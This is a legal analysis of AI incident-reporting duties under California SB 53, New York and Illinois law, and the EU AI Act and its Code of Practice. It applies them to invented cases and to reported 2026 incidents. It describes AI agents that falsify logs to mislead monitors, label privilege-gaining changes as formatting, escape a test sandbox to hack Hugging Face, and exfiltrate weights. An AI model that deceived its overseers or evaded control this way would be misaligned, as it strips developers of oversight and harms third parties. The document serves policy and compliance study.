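The deception must also serve *to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring*. This wording fits failed attempts as well as successful ones, so a developer should not dismiss an event just because the monitor caught it. Purpose is harder to establish, because a model may falsify a log to avoid detection, to get a better score on a task, or by mistake. The model's written reasoning is often the best evidence, but a model that deceives its developer may not write its reasons down.

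The exception for testing applies to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Developers test whether a model will deceive its monitors, and having to report every deception would discourage this testing. "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, so the exception does not cover an evaluation designed to measure something else, such as skill in chemistry.

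Finally, the deception must occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute doesn't set a baseline for measuring the increase. The most natural one is the developer's own view of the risk just before the event. The word "demonstrates" suggests that an event can count even if it only reveals a danger that already existed.

A large developer can measure the change against its own documents. Its framework must describe the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk, and how it manages the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Suppose the developer assumed in its last assessment that a monitor would catch 99 per cent of an agent's dangerous actions. After the agent evades the monitor, engineers test the same method repeatedly and the monitor catches only 60 per cent. The share it misses has risen from 1 per cent to 40 per cent. If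 the monitor was the main safeguard against an autonomous cyberattack, the increase in risk is hard to call immaterial.

Other evidence might include how often the model repeats the behavior and whether it was hiding something connected to a listed kind of conduct, such as a cyberattack. A model falsely claiming to have finished its tests is weaker evidence than a model concealing that it gained access to the servers where its weights are stored.

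When the increase in risk is measured against the developer's own expectations, a company that had already rated its model as extremely dangerous could argue that a new deception by the model added little risk, while a company that had rated it as safe would have to admit a large increase. Smaller frontier developers, which need not publish a framework, may have no written assessment to compare with.

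### The wider definition for employees

SB 53's second definition of a critical safety incident, in section 1107 of California's Labor Code, applies only to the employee protections. It has the same four tests as the first, with two changes. The tests cover any *foundation model*, including those trained with too little computing power to be frontier models. Unauthorized access to weights also counts if it causes damage to or loss of property, even if no one is hurt.

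A frontier developer might also keep an older model, trained with 5×10^25 operations. If thieves copied that model's weights and used the copy to wreck another company's computers, at a cost of $20 million, the developer would not have to report the theft, because the older model is below the threshold and nobody was injured. The theft would still be a critical safety incident under the Labor Code.

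The law does not protect every employee who complains about the theft. Whether an employee is covered depends partly on the Labor Code definition. A security engineer whose whole job is to guard the older model's weights would qualify. Section 1107.1 then determines what she may safely disclose. It protects her when she tells the Attorney General if she has reasonable cause to believe that the thieves' copy creates a specific and substantial danger because it could give expert help with a biological weapon, and that the danger meets the definition of catastrophic risk. This protection applies even though her employer had nothing to report to Cal OES. If she is worried only about the $20 million, these provisions probably do not protect her.

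Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the definition as a high bar and argues that employees should be able to raise concerns before they lead to such dramatic events. This criticism is partly misplaced, because employees can report a sufficiently serious danger before an incident occurs, and Luskin's list of qualifying incidents omits deception, which requires no injury. Her objection to the range of people covered is stronger. Consultants, outside auditors and employees whose work does not directly address these risks can all learn of a danger without being covered employees.

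### Four invented cases

*Stolen weights.* Hackers break into a developer's servers and copy the complete weights of a frontier model. The developer finds out the next morning, and there is no sign that anyone has used the copy.

The developer does not have to report the theft under SB 53. The theft meets two elements of the weights test, but no one was injured. The loss-of-control test also requires an injury, so the theft fails it even if losing a copy of the model counts as losing control. The theft fails the catastrophic-harm test because the hackers acted and the model did nothing on the statutory list. It fails the deception test because the model did not deceive anyone.

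Different facts would change the answer. If a buyer of the stolen copy used it in an attack that injured two bystanders, the weights test would probably apply. If the model had copied out its own weights during routine work and altered the transfer records so that the developer's monitor would miss it, the developer would have a strong reason to report immediately under the deception test, even if no one was injured.

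Suppose a company asks an agent to manage its payments. Without being told to, the agent exploits a flaw in a supplier's system and steals $40 million, which it moves into the company's account. Nobody at the company notices for two days.

The theft is a loss of control on most readings, but it injured nobody. Unsupervised theft is also a listed kind of conduct under the catastrophic-harm test. The statute covers conduct that would be theft if a human had done it, so it doesn't matter whether software can commit a crime. The loss is $40 million, so the theft is not reportable on the reading that requires harm above the $1 billion threshold.

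The other reading also depends on how much money the flaw allowed the agent to access. If it was no more than $60 million, there was never a material risk of a loss above $1 billion. If the flaw opened accounts holding $3 billion, and only a bank's transfer limit stopped the agent, the developer has to consider whether there was such a risk. Under the deception test, the agent's deception of the supplier does not matter, but falsifying the records that its developer uses to monitor it would.

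A man pretends to be a novelist to get past the safeguards of a chatbot based on a frontier model, then uses it to plan an attack with a conventional weapon. The attack kills 12 people.

The developer probably does not have to report this event, despite the number of deaths. The man had an ordinary account and no access to the weights, and he was the one who deceived the model. The catastrophic-harm test would not apply even with 100 deaths, because the weapon is not chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, a human directed the violence, and the model did what its user wanted.

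The event might still be reportable under the loss-of-control test. If control means that a model follows its developer's rules, the man's trick defeated that control and people died. If loss of control requires that nobody could direct or stop the model, the test is not met, because the man was directing it throughout. The second reading seems more likely, but the term is undefined, and its meaning could decide whether the event is reportable.

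The catastrophic-harm test becomes relevant to a chemical weapon if the model gave expert-level help that was not already available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. If 39 survivors were seriously injured, the total of deaths and serious injuries would be 51, which is above the test's threshold. With fewer serious injuries, whether the event is reportable would again depend on the disputed meaning of "harm".

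*Hidden actions during ordinary work.* A developer uses its own frontier model to maintain internal software, and a monitor checks each change the model makes. The model labels some changes as routine formatting although they give it access to more machines. An engineer discovers this three weeks later. The model has damaged nothing.

Only the deception test can apply, and most of its conditions are easily met. The labels were false, they misled the developer's own monitor, and the model was doing ordinary work. The model's purpose needs some investigation, but false labels that repeatedly hide the same kind of change are unlikely to be accidental.

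Whether the company should report therefore depends on whether the incident materially increased catastrophic risk. If the machines held only test data and the model used them to finish its work faster, the company could reasonably conclude that it had not, and should record why. If the machines included the systems that store weights or control the monitor, the company should report the incident, because the model would have shown that it could evade control undetected for three weeks. An earlier risk assessment probably assumed that it could not.

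### The Hugging Face incident

California officials say OpenAI did not have to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local, the news site that published the article, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

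Neither remark, as quoted, explains which elements were missing, but the reason is easy to infer for three of the tests. The weights test and the loss-of-control test are not met because none of the published accounts mentions a death or bodily injury. Fortune (2026) described the models as having broken away from human control, but the loss-of-control test also requires a death or bodily injury.

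It is less clear whether the incident meets the catastrophic-harm test. The agents carried out a cyberattack, apparently with no meaningful human supervision, and in doing so escaped their developer's control. That matches two of the listed kinds of conduct. However, no published account puts the damage near $1 billion, so the incident fails the test if the harm itself must cross that threshold. If smaller harm is enough, someone would have to show that the attack created a foreseeable and material risk of damage on that scale. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) quotes the Attorney General's claim that the incident was "entirely foreseeable". The statute also uses the word "foreseeable", but the risk of a billion-dollar loss would have to be foreseeable, not just the break-in.

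The act's remaining test, for deception, requires no harm, and the exception for evaluations applies only to that test. If an agent under evaluation escaped control and hurt someone, the developer would have to report it whatever the evaluation was for. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore goes too far in describing the act as covering only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

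The exception may not have covered OpenAI's evaluation either. It applies to an evaluation designed to elicit deception that subverts the developer's controls, and by KQED's account OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking. OpenAI could reply that hacking largely means getting around controls, often by deceit, and that it had switched off safety filters precisely to see what its models would do. But it had asked them to attack the targets in the exercise, not to break out of the test environment or falsify their own records, and it had tried to keep them off the internet. The exception therefore looks like a weak defense on the ordinary meaning of "designed to elicit".

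There is also evidence of deceptive techniques, because METR found that agents had falsified the developer's activity logs. The agents' use of stolen credentials against Hugging Face is less useful evidence here because it deceived a third party rather than the developer.

OpenAI's better arguments concern purpose and risk. The agents were trying to do well in a test, and if they altered their logs to satisfy the program that scored them, it is debatable whether their purpose was to subvert monitoring. METR found that the successful falsifications were always small in scale, so OpenAI could argue that they do not demonstrate any material increase in catastrophic risk.

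The strength of that last argument depends on how much of the incident can be considered. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in an internal OpenAI service, used it to gain wider privileges and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions in the attack. The whole episode is substantial evidence that the models could carry out a serious cyberattack on their own. But the statute requires the *deception* to occur in a manner that demonstrates the increased risk. A strict reading would focus on the falsified logs rather than the break-in. A more liberal reading would treat the concealment and the attack as one course of conduct.

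It is therefore arguable whether the incident met the deception test, though OpenAI had respectable grounds for concluding that it did not. Snow's statement does not settle the question, because he spoke on 10 August, before METR published its findings about the logs in late August. The spokesperson's later comment was about cybersecurity incidents in general and, as quoted, did not address deception. A developer in OpenAI's position should have applied the four tests again once it knew about the falsified records, even if its July decision was sound.

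An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies about the incident, according to KQED, which cited Bloomberg. The reported statement did not mention Cal OES. In August, the company also acknowledged a gap in the law by asking California to require monitoring for this kind of conduct during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

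Mission Local also reported that SB 53 did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the takeover of the German wiki. Published accounts of the Anthropic and wiki incidents mention no injuries, so deception is again the only realistic ground for reporting them. Anthropic's malicious-package case is hard to classify because the model's references to a simulation would have misled one of the company's newer monitors. If the model was mistaken or careless, it did not use a deceptive technique, but it may have done so if it wrote those words to make a monitor ignore it.

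How Cal OES handles such borderline cases will matter for some time. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, argues that California's early choices, including how it sorts information about incidents, will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

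### How New York and Illinois differ

New York and Illinois use California's four tests and its definition of catastrophic risk. The texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly word both the same way as California's, except for capitalization and punctuation, so the four invented cases would raise the same questions in all three states. The states differ in the surrounding provisions.

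The states differ in how sure a developer must be that an incident has occurred. California's SB 53 refers to "discovering" a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, the developer need only have learned facts that support a *reasonable belief* that one has occurred. A company that strongly suspects its model of deceiving a monitor, but is still investigating, therefore has a better argument for waiting to report in California than in the other two states.

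The three acts also differ in the evidence they give of what "loss of control" means. New York's legislature copied California's finding about catastrophic risks but left out the part that gives loss of control as an example, and the Illinois act has no findings. Lawyers in New York and Illinois can still point to the contrast between losing control and evading it, which appears in all three texts.

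The laws differ more for employees. Illinois protects covered employees but uses one definition of a critical safety incident for the whole act. That definition covers only frontier models and does not count property damage after a weight theft, so the engineer who guards only the older, smaller model might lack protection there. However, an Illinois employee may take a concern directly to the state agency that receives incident reports, while California's list of recipients does not include its equivalent agency. None of the ten section headings in New York's article concerns employee protection.

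Illinois also defines deployment slightly differently. In all three states, giving a model to an outside party mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment, and Illinois also excludes giving it to one mainly for research. This difference should rarely affect incident reporting, because catastrophic risk can also arise from developing, storing or using a model.

New York and Illinois have clearer ways to revise the tests than California does. The offices that review incidents in both states must include any recommended changes to the law in their periodic reports, and New York's article has a section on rulemaking authority. California's Department of Technology must review three definitions every year, but "critical safety incident" is not among them. Until a legislature or court clarifies the wording, an event like the Hugging Face break-in in 2027 could go before officials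 in three states, who might interpret the same words differently.

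## Deciding whether an event is a serious incident under EU law

An event that meets none of the four American tests may still be reportable in the EU. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents, and to report relevant information about them and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. The provider must also inform national authorities where appropriate.

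The definition of a *serious incident* is in Article 3(49), which Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces. It covers an AI system's malfunctions, and other incidents of such a system, if they lead "directly or indirectly" to one of four kinds of harm:

1. a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
2. serious and irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
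3. a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
4. serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU threshold for harmful events is much lower than California's. One death is enough, even if nobody lost control of the model and no weapon of mass destruction was involved. But the EU definition is narrower for events that cause no harm, because it has no equivalent of California's deception test. A model that secretly disables its developer's monitors causes a serious incident only if one of the four harms follows.

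Much of the uncertainty is about severity. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the definition are undefined or vague, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raises the question of how anyone could apply the threshold uniformly. Draft Commission guidance on a different reporting duty offers some help because that duty uses the same definition. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the significance of the damaged property and whether the damage is permanent both matter under the draft. If an agent deletes a company's customer database, the harm is probably serious if there is no backup, but probably not if staff restore the database from a backup within an hour.

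The item on fundamental rights does not include the word "serious". Read literally, it would cover a recruitment tool's rejection of a single job applicant, if the rejection breached EU equality law. A regulator might hesitate to read it that broadly, since the term being defined is a *serious* incident, but a provider can't safely dismiss a breach of rights just because it affected only one person.

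The infrastructure item covers a disruption only if it is both serious and irreversible. In the earlier example of an unsupervised attack on a port, engineers stopped the attack after $90 million of damage. If the port was working normally a week later, the disruption was arguably reversible. The provider would still have to report the attack, because it would count as serious harm to property.

"Directly or indirectly" covers events where a person acts between the AI system's output and the harm, as in the earlier case of the chatbot whose advice about medicine put a user in hospital. If the harm to the user's health was serious, it would be hard to deny under EU law that a malfunction had indirectly led to it, even though a developer in California could dispute that it had lost control of the model. The definition sets no limit on how indirect the connection can be, so a provider still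 has to judge whether the output contributed to the harm.

### A duty on models and a definition about systems

Article 55 applies to the provider of a *model*, but Article 3(49) refers to an incident or malfunctioning of an *AI system*. Under recital 97 of the Act, a model is not a system by itself. It becomes part of one when someone adds other components, such as a user interface.

This mismatch causes two problems. First, if thieves copy a model's weights from a storage server, no AI system has malfunctioned, so it is debatable whether there has been an incident "of an AI system". Second, one company may build its system on another company's model. Suppose a software firm uses a frontier model in a tool that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first, and the tool's bad advice leads to a death. The system belongs to the software firm, so the model's provider might argue that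 the incident does too.

Recital 115 helps with the hospital case because it calls for the provider to report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident" (*Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, ai-act-law.eu). Recitals explain a law and cannot create duties, but this one suggests that the provider's duty still applies when its model is used in other companies' products. Otherwise, a provider that mainly sells access to its models would have little to report. The recital is less helpful with stolen weights, because it still requires a serious incident.

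An agent is clearly an AI system, because it combines a model with tools and the software that runs them. The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems therefore meet this part of the definition.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice is a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared to help providers show that they comply with the Act. The AI Office published the final version on 10 July 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). Commitment 9 in the safety and security chapter covers incident reporting (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025).

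The Code largely avoids the problem of models and systems because its test is whether the provider's *model* was involved, directly or indirectly, in what happened. The provider in the hospital case would therefore have to report the death. It would not need proof, because the Code also covers cases where the provider suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm.

Under Measure 9.1, signatories also commit to looking outside their own systems for incidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. To make reporting easier, they must tell users, companies that build on the model and other third parties about any direct channels to the provider or the authorities. The Code also suggests ways to monitor a model after its release. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points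 out that one is to watch software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use. Hennis adds that a wiki full of agents is such a pattern.

The Code's largest addition to the four harms in Article 3(49) of the Act is a "serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks", listed in Measure 9.3. *Exfiltration* means that an unauthorized person, or the model itself, accesses the weights in their secure storage or transfers them out of it. Access alone is enough, even if nobody uses the weights or gets hurt, whereas California's weights test requires a death or bodily injury.

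It is unclear whether such a breach must be reported if it leads to none of the Act's four harms. Measure 9.3 mentions breaches where it sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. On a narrow reading, the measure therefore only shortens the deadline for a breach that already meets the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49).

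The broader reading treats a serious breach as reportable in itself. This fits the Code's text better, because copying weights rarely causes any of the four harms directly, so a rule that expressly mentions such copying would otherwise have almost no effect. The Code's recitals also call for interpreting the Code in line with its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. Legal commentators seem to assume the broader reading. For example, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists cybersecurity breaches alongside deaths and infrastructure failures, with no further condition.

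A provider that has signed the Code should therefore report a theft of its weights. But the Code cannot amend the Act, so a provider that has not signed has a good argument that a theft with no further consequences is not a serious incident.

The Code also applies "serious" to breaches, but does not define it there. A workable reading is that a cyberattack counts if it gets past someone's security in a significant way. The glossary suggests that every cyberattack is a serious breach, because it explains that "including" introduces the minimum that a term covers. That reading is too broad, since an agent that tried one wrong password on a website would then trigger a report to EU authorities.

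Near misses are not reportable by themselves. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories still need some way of recording near misses, because they use them to identify risks and to decide when to revise their safety documents.

### Signatories and other providers

OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories also included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the reporting commitment, and Meta declined to sign.

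Signing the Code of Practice makes compliance with the Act easier to prove, but does not change what the Act requires. Under Article 55(2), reproduced by Springlex (2024), providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they meet their obligations until a harmonized European standard exists. A provider that follows neither a code nor such a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes this as a free choice between the Code and other appropriate methods.

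A non-signatory would probably need a written procedure for finding incidents, its own criteria for deciding which are serious, and records showing that it applied them. It could set a higher threshold than the Code does for cybersecurity breaches, but it would have to defend that choice to the Commission. It could not set a higher threshold for the four harms in the Act.

More companies may face this choice than the Code's drafters had in mind. The experts who led the drafting wrote in a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they had assumed the systemic risk rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

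### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 contains a separate duty to report serious incidents, which is easy to confuse with the one in Article 55. It applies to providers of *high-risk AI systems*, such as software that sorts job applications or assesses creditworthiness. They report to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred (Future of Life Institute, *Article 73*), and the national authorities then notify the Commission. Coverage depends on how the system is used, so a small company with a modest model can be covered, while the provider of a very powerful model is covered only if it also provides a high-risk system.

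One event can trigger both duties. If a developer builds its own frontier model into a recruitment tool and the tool discriminates unlawfully, the developer may have to report this to a national authority under Article 73 and to the AI Office under Article 55. The Code expressly leaves Article 73 duties unchanged.

In September 2025, the Commission published a reporting form and draft guidance for Article 73. The guidance, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (European Commission, 2025), is about high-risk systems, so a frontier developer can use its explanation of the shared definition but should not follow its reporting procedure. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticize the draft for assuming that a single system causes each incident, when harm can also come from several systems reacting to one another. This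 criticism would matter a great deal if agents from three developers together caused a power failure and each developer blamed the other two. It matters less for incidents like the Hugging Face one, where all the agents belonged to one company.

The Article 73 duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved them to that date in July 2026, so older material gives the wrong one. For example, the Commission's announcement of the draft guidance, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, gives August 2026. According to *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026), the rules for high-risk systems are therefore not yet in operation, while those for general-purpose models are. As of December 2026, a frontier developer needs to concentrate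 on Article 55.

### Incidents during testing

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. A developer might argue that the Act does not apply to such events, and two provisions support that argument. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before it goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63), quoted in the Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 55, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A model outside that definition can't be a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, so Article 55 would not apply to it.

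Both exclusions end when the model goes on the market, so neither applies to a test that goes wrong on a model Europeans can already buy. Switching off the model's safety filters for the test should make no difference, because under the Code a "model" generally covers its different versions, including the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards.

Incidents involving unreleased models are harder to classify. A developer can argue that the exclusions apply because their text contains no exception for tests that go badly. Article 2(8) makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent's accidental escape from a simulation doesn't fit this definition well, because the agent was never supposed to be in the real world.

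The argument for coverage starts with Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Recital 115 likewise refers to a serious incident caused by "the development or use" of a model. The developer could reply that development continues after release, so these words still have a purpose even if the Act doesn't cover anything before release. That reply is harder to make under the Code's recitals, which refer to development "before and after a model has been placed on the market". But those recitals bind only signatories, and they can't override an exclusion in the Act.

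One could also argue that the exclusion frees researchers from regulatory burdens only while the consequences of their work stay inside the laboratory. Once an agent is inside another company's live systems, the activity is no longer only a test and may affect businesses and users across the EU market. The Act would then cover the break-in, even though the exclusion still protects the evaluation. The weakness of this argument is that Article 55 applies only if the model is a general-purpose AI model, and the definition in Article 3(63) depends on how the developer was using the model, not on the consequences.

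For a model that has never been on the market, the AI Act's wording therefore slightly supports the view that the developer need not report, but its purpose supports reporting. Reporting is the less risky choice, because an unnecessary report takes some staff time, while a missing one could be a violation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that reporting laws cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. An explicit rule in the Act would settle whether developers must report them.

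### Hugging Face

OpenAI notified the Commission about the Hugging Face break-in. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed this on 23 July 2026 and spoke of "good collaboration" with the company, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Commission officials later told Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their incidents before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. OpenAI must therefore have told the Commission by 21 July, within about a day of tracing the intrusion to its agents.

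OpenAI may not have been required to make the notification. Financial Express describes both companies' briefings as voluntary, and one official said the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally". Stegmüller reports in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that the AI Office has since demanded detailed information from both companies.

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

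The incident does not fit easily into Article 3(49). Nobody died or suffered a reported injury. Even if Hugging Face's platform counted as critical infrastructure, no published account describes an irreversible disruption. That leaves harm to property and breaches of fundamental rights. The agents broke into live systems and took credentials, which caused Hugging Face expense and trouble, but credentials can be replaced, and the draft guidance considers whether harm is permanent. A breach of fundamental rights would be a stronger ground if the agents had obtained personal data, since EU data protection law protects a fundamental right, but it is unclear from the published facts whether they did.

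The answer is much clearer under the Code, which OpenAI has signed. The agents carried out a successful cyberattack on another company. On the broader reading of Measure 9.3, this was a serious cybersecurity breach that OpenAI had to report whether or not it caused one of the Act's four harms.

The testing exclusion may not cover the whole attack. Swissinfo reports that the test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market at the time, the exclusion did not cover its part in the attack, even if it covered the other model's part.

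The claim that the incident was reportable is therefore sound for a company that has signed the Code, but less certain under the Act alone. The warning about future incidents is convincing. Suppose a company that has not signed the Code is testing a single unreleased model, and the model breaks into a supplier's network and reads some technical files. The event would closely resemble the Hugging Face break-in, but the company could argue, and might well be right, that the Act did not apply to the test, that the Code did not bind it and that no serious harm had occurred.

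The same analysis applies to Anthropic's incidents. The malicious package incident was probably a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. The incident in which a model reached a company's database might also meet the definition in Article 3(49) if the data included personal information.

### The German wiki

Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported its agents' takeover of DseWiki. On 7 September, ABC Color quoted Regnier, responding to the wiki story, as confirming that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI and was examining it. He would not say when it had arrived. Hennis also says the report concerned the wiki. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says that OpenAI did not report the incident.

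The evidence that a report was filed is stronger, because it includes a quotation from the Commission's spokesperson, while Euractiv gives no quotation for its contrary statement. But the words attributed to Regnier do not include the wiki's name, so he could have meant an earlier report. Even if the report did concern the wiki, the Commission has not said which legal provision it was filed under.

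Hennis doubts that OpenAI owed a report. He finds no death, no disruption of critical infrastructure and no published sign of a breach of fundamental rights. The fourth harm, to property, is arguable, but he considers agents posting on a dormant wiki far from serious harm. That seems right, even though a moderator had to spend time deleting their pages.

The argument for reporting is stronger under the Code. According to ABC Color, some agents tried to exploit security flaws in the site. If they succeeded, there may have been a cybersecurity breach, but it would be hard to call it serious without evidence that they obtained sensitive data or took control of the server. The incident looks more like a warning about what the agents might do elsewhere.

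OpenAI had reasons to file a report even if the law did not require one. It had just publicly acknowledged that its disclosure practices needed to expand, and a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad. Hennis also points to the Code's recital that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes it easier for a company to report an event when it is unsure. Outsiders can't infer from a voluntary report that the next company in the same position must file one.

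### RubyGems

RubyGems is an online registry where programmers download software packages. In September 2026, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, including by trying to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI responded that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit any flaw.

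A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal report. In the remarks Euractiv reported, the spokesperson did not say that a report was due. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be.

If OpenAI's account is right, nothing reportable happened, because using a public registry for harmless tasks injures nobody and breaches no one's security. If the researchers' account is right, the agents attempted an attack, but a failed attempt causes none of the harms in Article 3(49). It might fall under the Code's reference to "cyberattacks", though an unsuccessful attack is not a breach in the ordinary sense. The event would be a near miss, and potentially an important one, since tampering with a popular package can affect every program that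 uses it.

OpenAI is still responsible for investigating, even though it cannot confirm the attack. Under the Code, a signatory that reasonably suspects its model caused a serious breach must report it without waiting for certainty. That rule is less useful here because the main doubt is whether a breach happened at all. If the logs later showed that an agent had got into the registry's systems or altered a package, OpenAI would have to reconsider.

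Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, since the only incident Euractiv accepts that the company reported was also the most serious. That pattern is harder to explain if OpenAI also reported the wiki incident, because it would then have reported unwanted posts on a dormant site but not the more dangerous attempted attack on the RubyGems software registry. OpenAI may have accepted the facts about the wiki but disputed those about RubyGems.

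### The four invented cases under EU law

The table shows how EU law would apply to the four invented cases from the American section if the model had systemic risk and were already on the European market.

| Case | SB 53 | Article 3(49) alone | Provider that has signed the Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen weights, no known use | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Reportable |
| Agent steals $40 million | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable | Reportable |
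| Chatbot helps plan an attack that kills 12 | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable | Probably reportable |
| Hidden actions during ordinary work | Depends on the increase in catastrophic risk | Not reportable | Reportable only if the model accessed weights without authorization or caused another serious breach |

The theft of the weights has injured nobody and the developer still has its own copy, so serious harm to property is difficult to establish. A signatory to the Code must still report the theft because the Code specifically mentions the copying of weights.

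The $40 million theft is probably serious harm to property, even though the supplier lost money rather than a physical object. If the company returned the full amount the next day, it could argue that the harm was neither permanent nor serious. A signatory would have a weaker argument, because the agent also carried out a successful cyberattack by exploiting a flaw in the supplier's system.

EU and California law differ most on the attack that kills 12 people. Under EU law, it does not matter what kind of weapon the man used or whether a human directed the violence. The deaths meet the first item in the definition if the model's help contributed to them, even indirectly. The man had to trick the chatbot past its safeguards, and a safeguard that fails in this way has malfunctioned in any ordinary sense. This answers the objection a provider could raise that there was no "incident or malfunctioning"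 because the chatbot simply answered a user's questions. The provider would have no duty to report if everything the chatbot told the man was useless or he ignored it, because there would be no causal link to the deaths.

In the case of the hidden actions, the model misled its developer's monitor for three weeks but caused no harm, so Article 3(49) does not apply. If the model used its new access to open the secure storage that holds its own weights, the Code would treat that as exfiltration, even if it copied nothing. Otherwise, a signatory could record the episode as a near miss and would not have to report it to the AI Office as a serious incident, though California law might require the same developer to file a report.

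## Deadlines and recipients

A developer with users in California, New York, Illinois and the EU may have to report a single incident to at least five authorities, with deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days. The table lists the deadlines for a first report.

| Law | Deadline | The clock starts when | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days | the developer discovers the critical safety incident | Cal OES |
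| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours | there is a determination that an incident has occurred, or the developer learns enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 72 hours | the developer learns enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
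| All three states, in an emergency | 24 hours | the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay | not specified | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Code of Practice: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities |
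| Code of Practice: serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights | 5 days | same | same |
| Code of Practice: death | 10 days | same | same |
| Code of Practice: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | same | same |

The Illinois incident reporting deadline applies from 1 January 2027, like the rest of the act, because the reporting section contains no 2028 start date. Davis Wright Tremaine nevertheless lists incident reporting among the duties that begin in 2028.

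The Code's four periods bind only providers that have signed it. For other providers, the only deadline is "without undue delay". They could use the Code's periods as a benchmark, but the Commission might expect a faster report in an urgent case. For signatories, each period is an outer limit. The Code also commits them to report without undue delay, so a signatory that has all the facts on the first day has no good reason to wait until the fifteenth. The Code allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances", which Measure 9.3 doesn't define.

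Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, sets similar deadlines. According to Latham & Watkins, they are 15 days in general, 10 days if the incident may have caused a death, and two days for widespread infringements or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 has no equivalent of the Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. A frontier developer that relied on a summary of Article 73 after a theft of its model weights could therefore miss the Code's deadline by 10 days.

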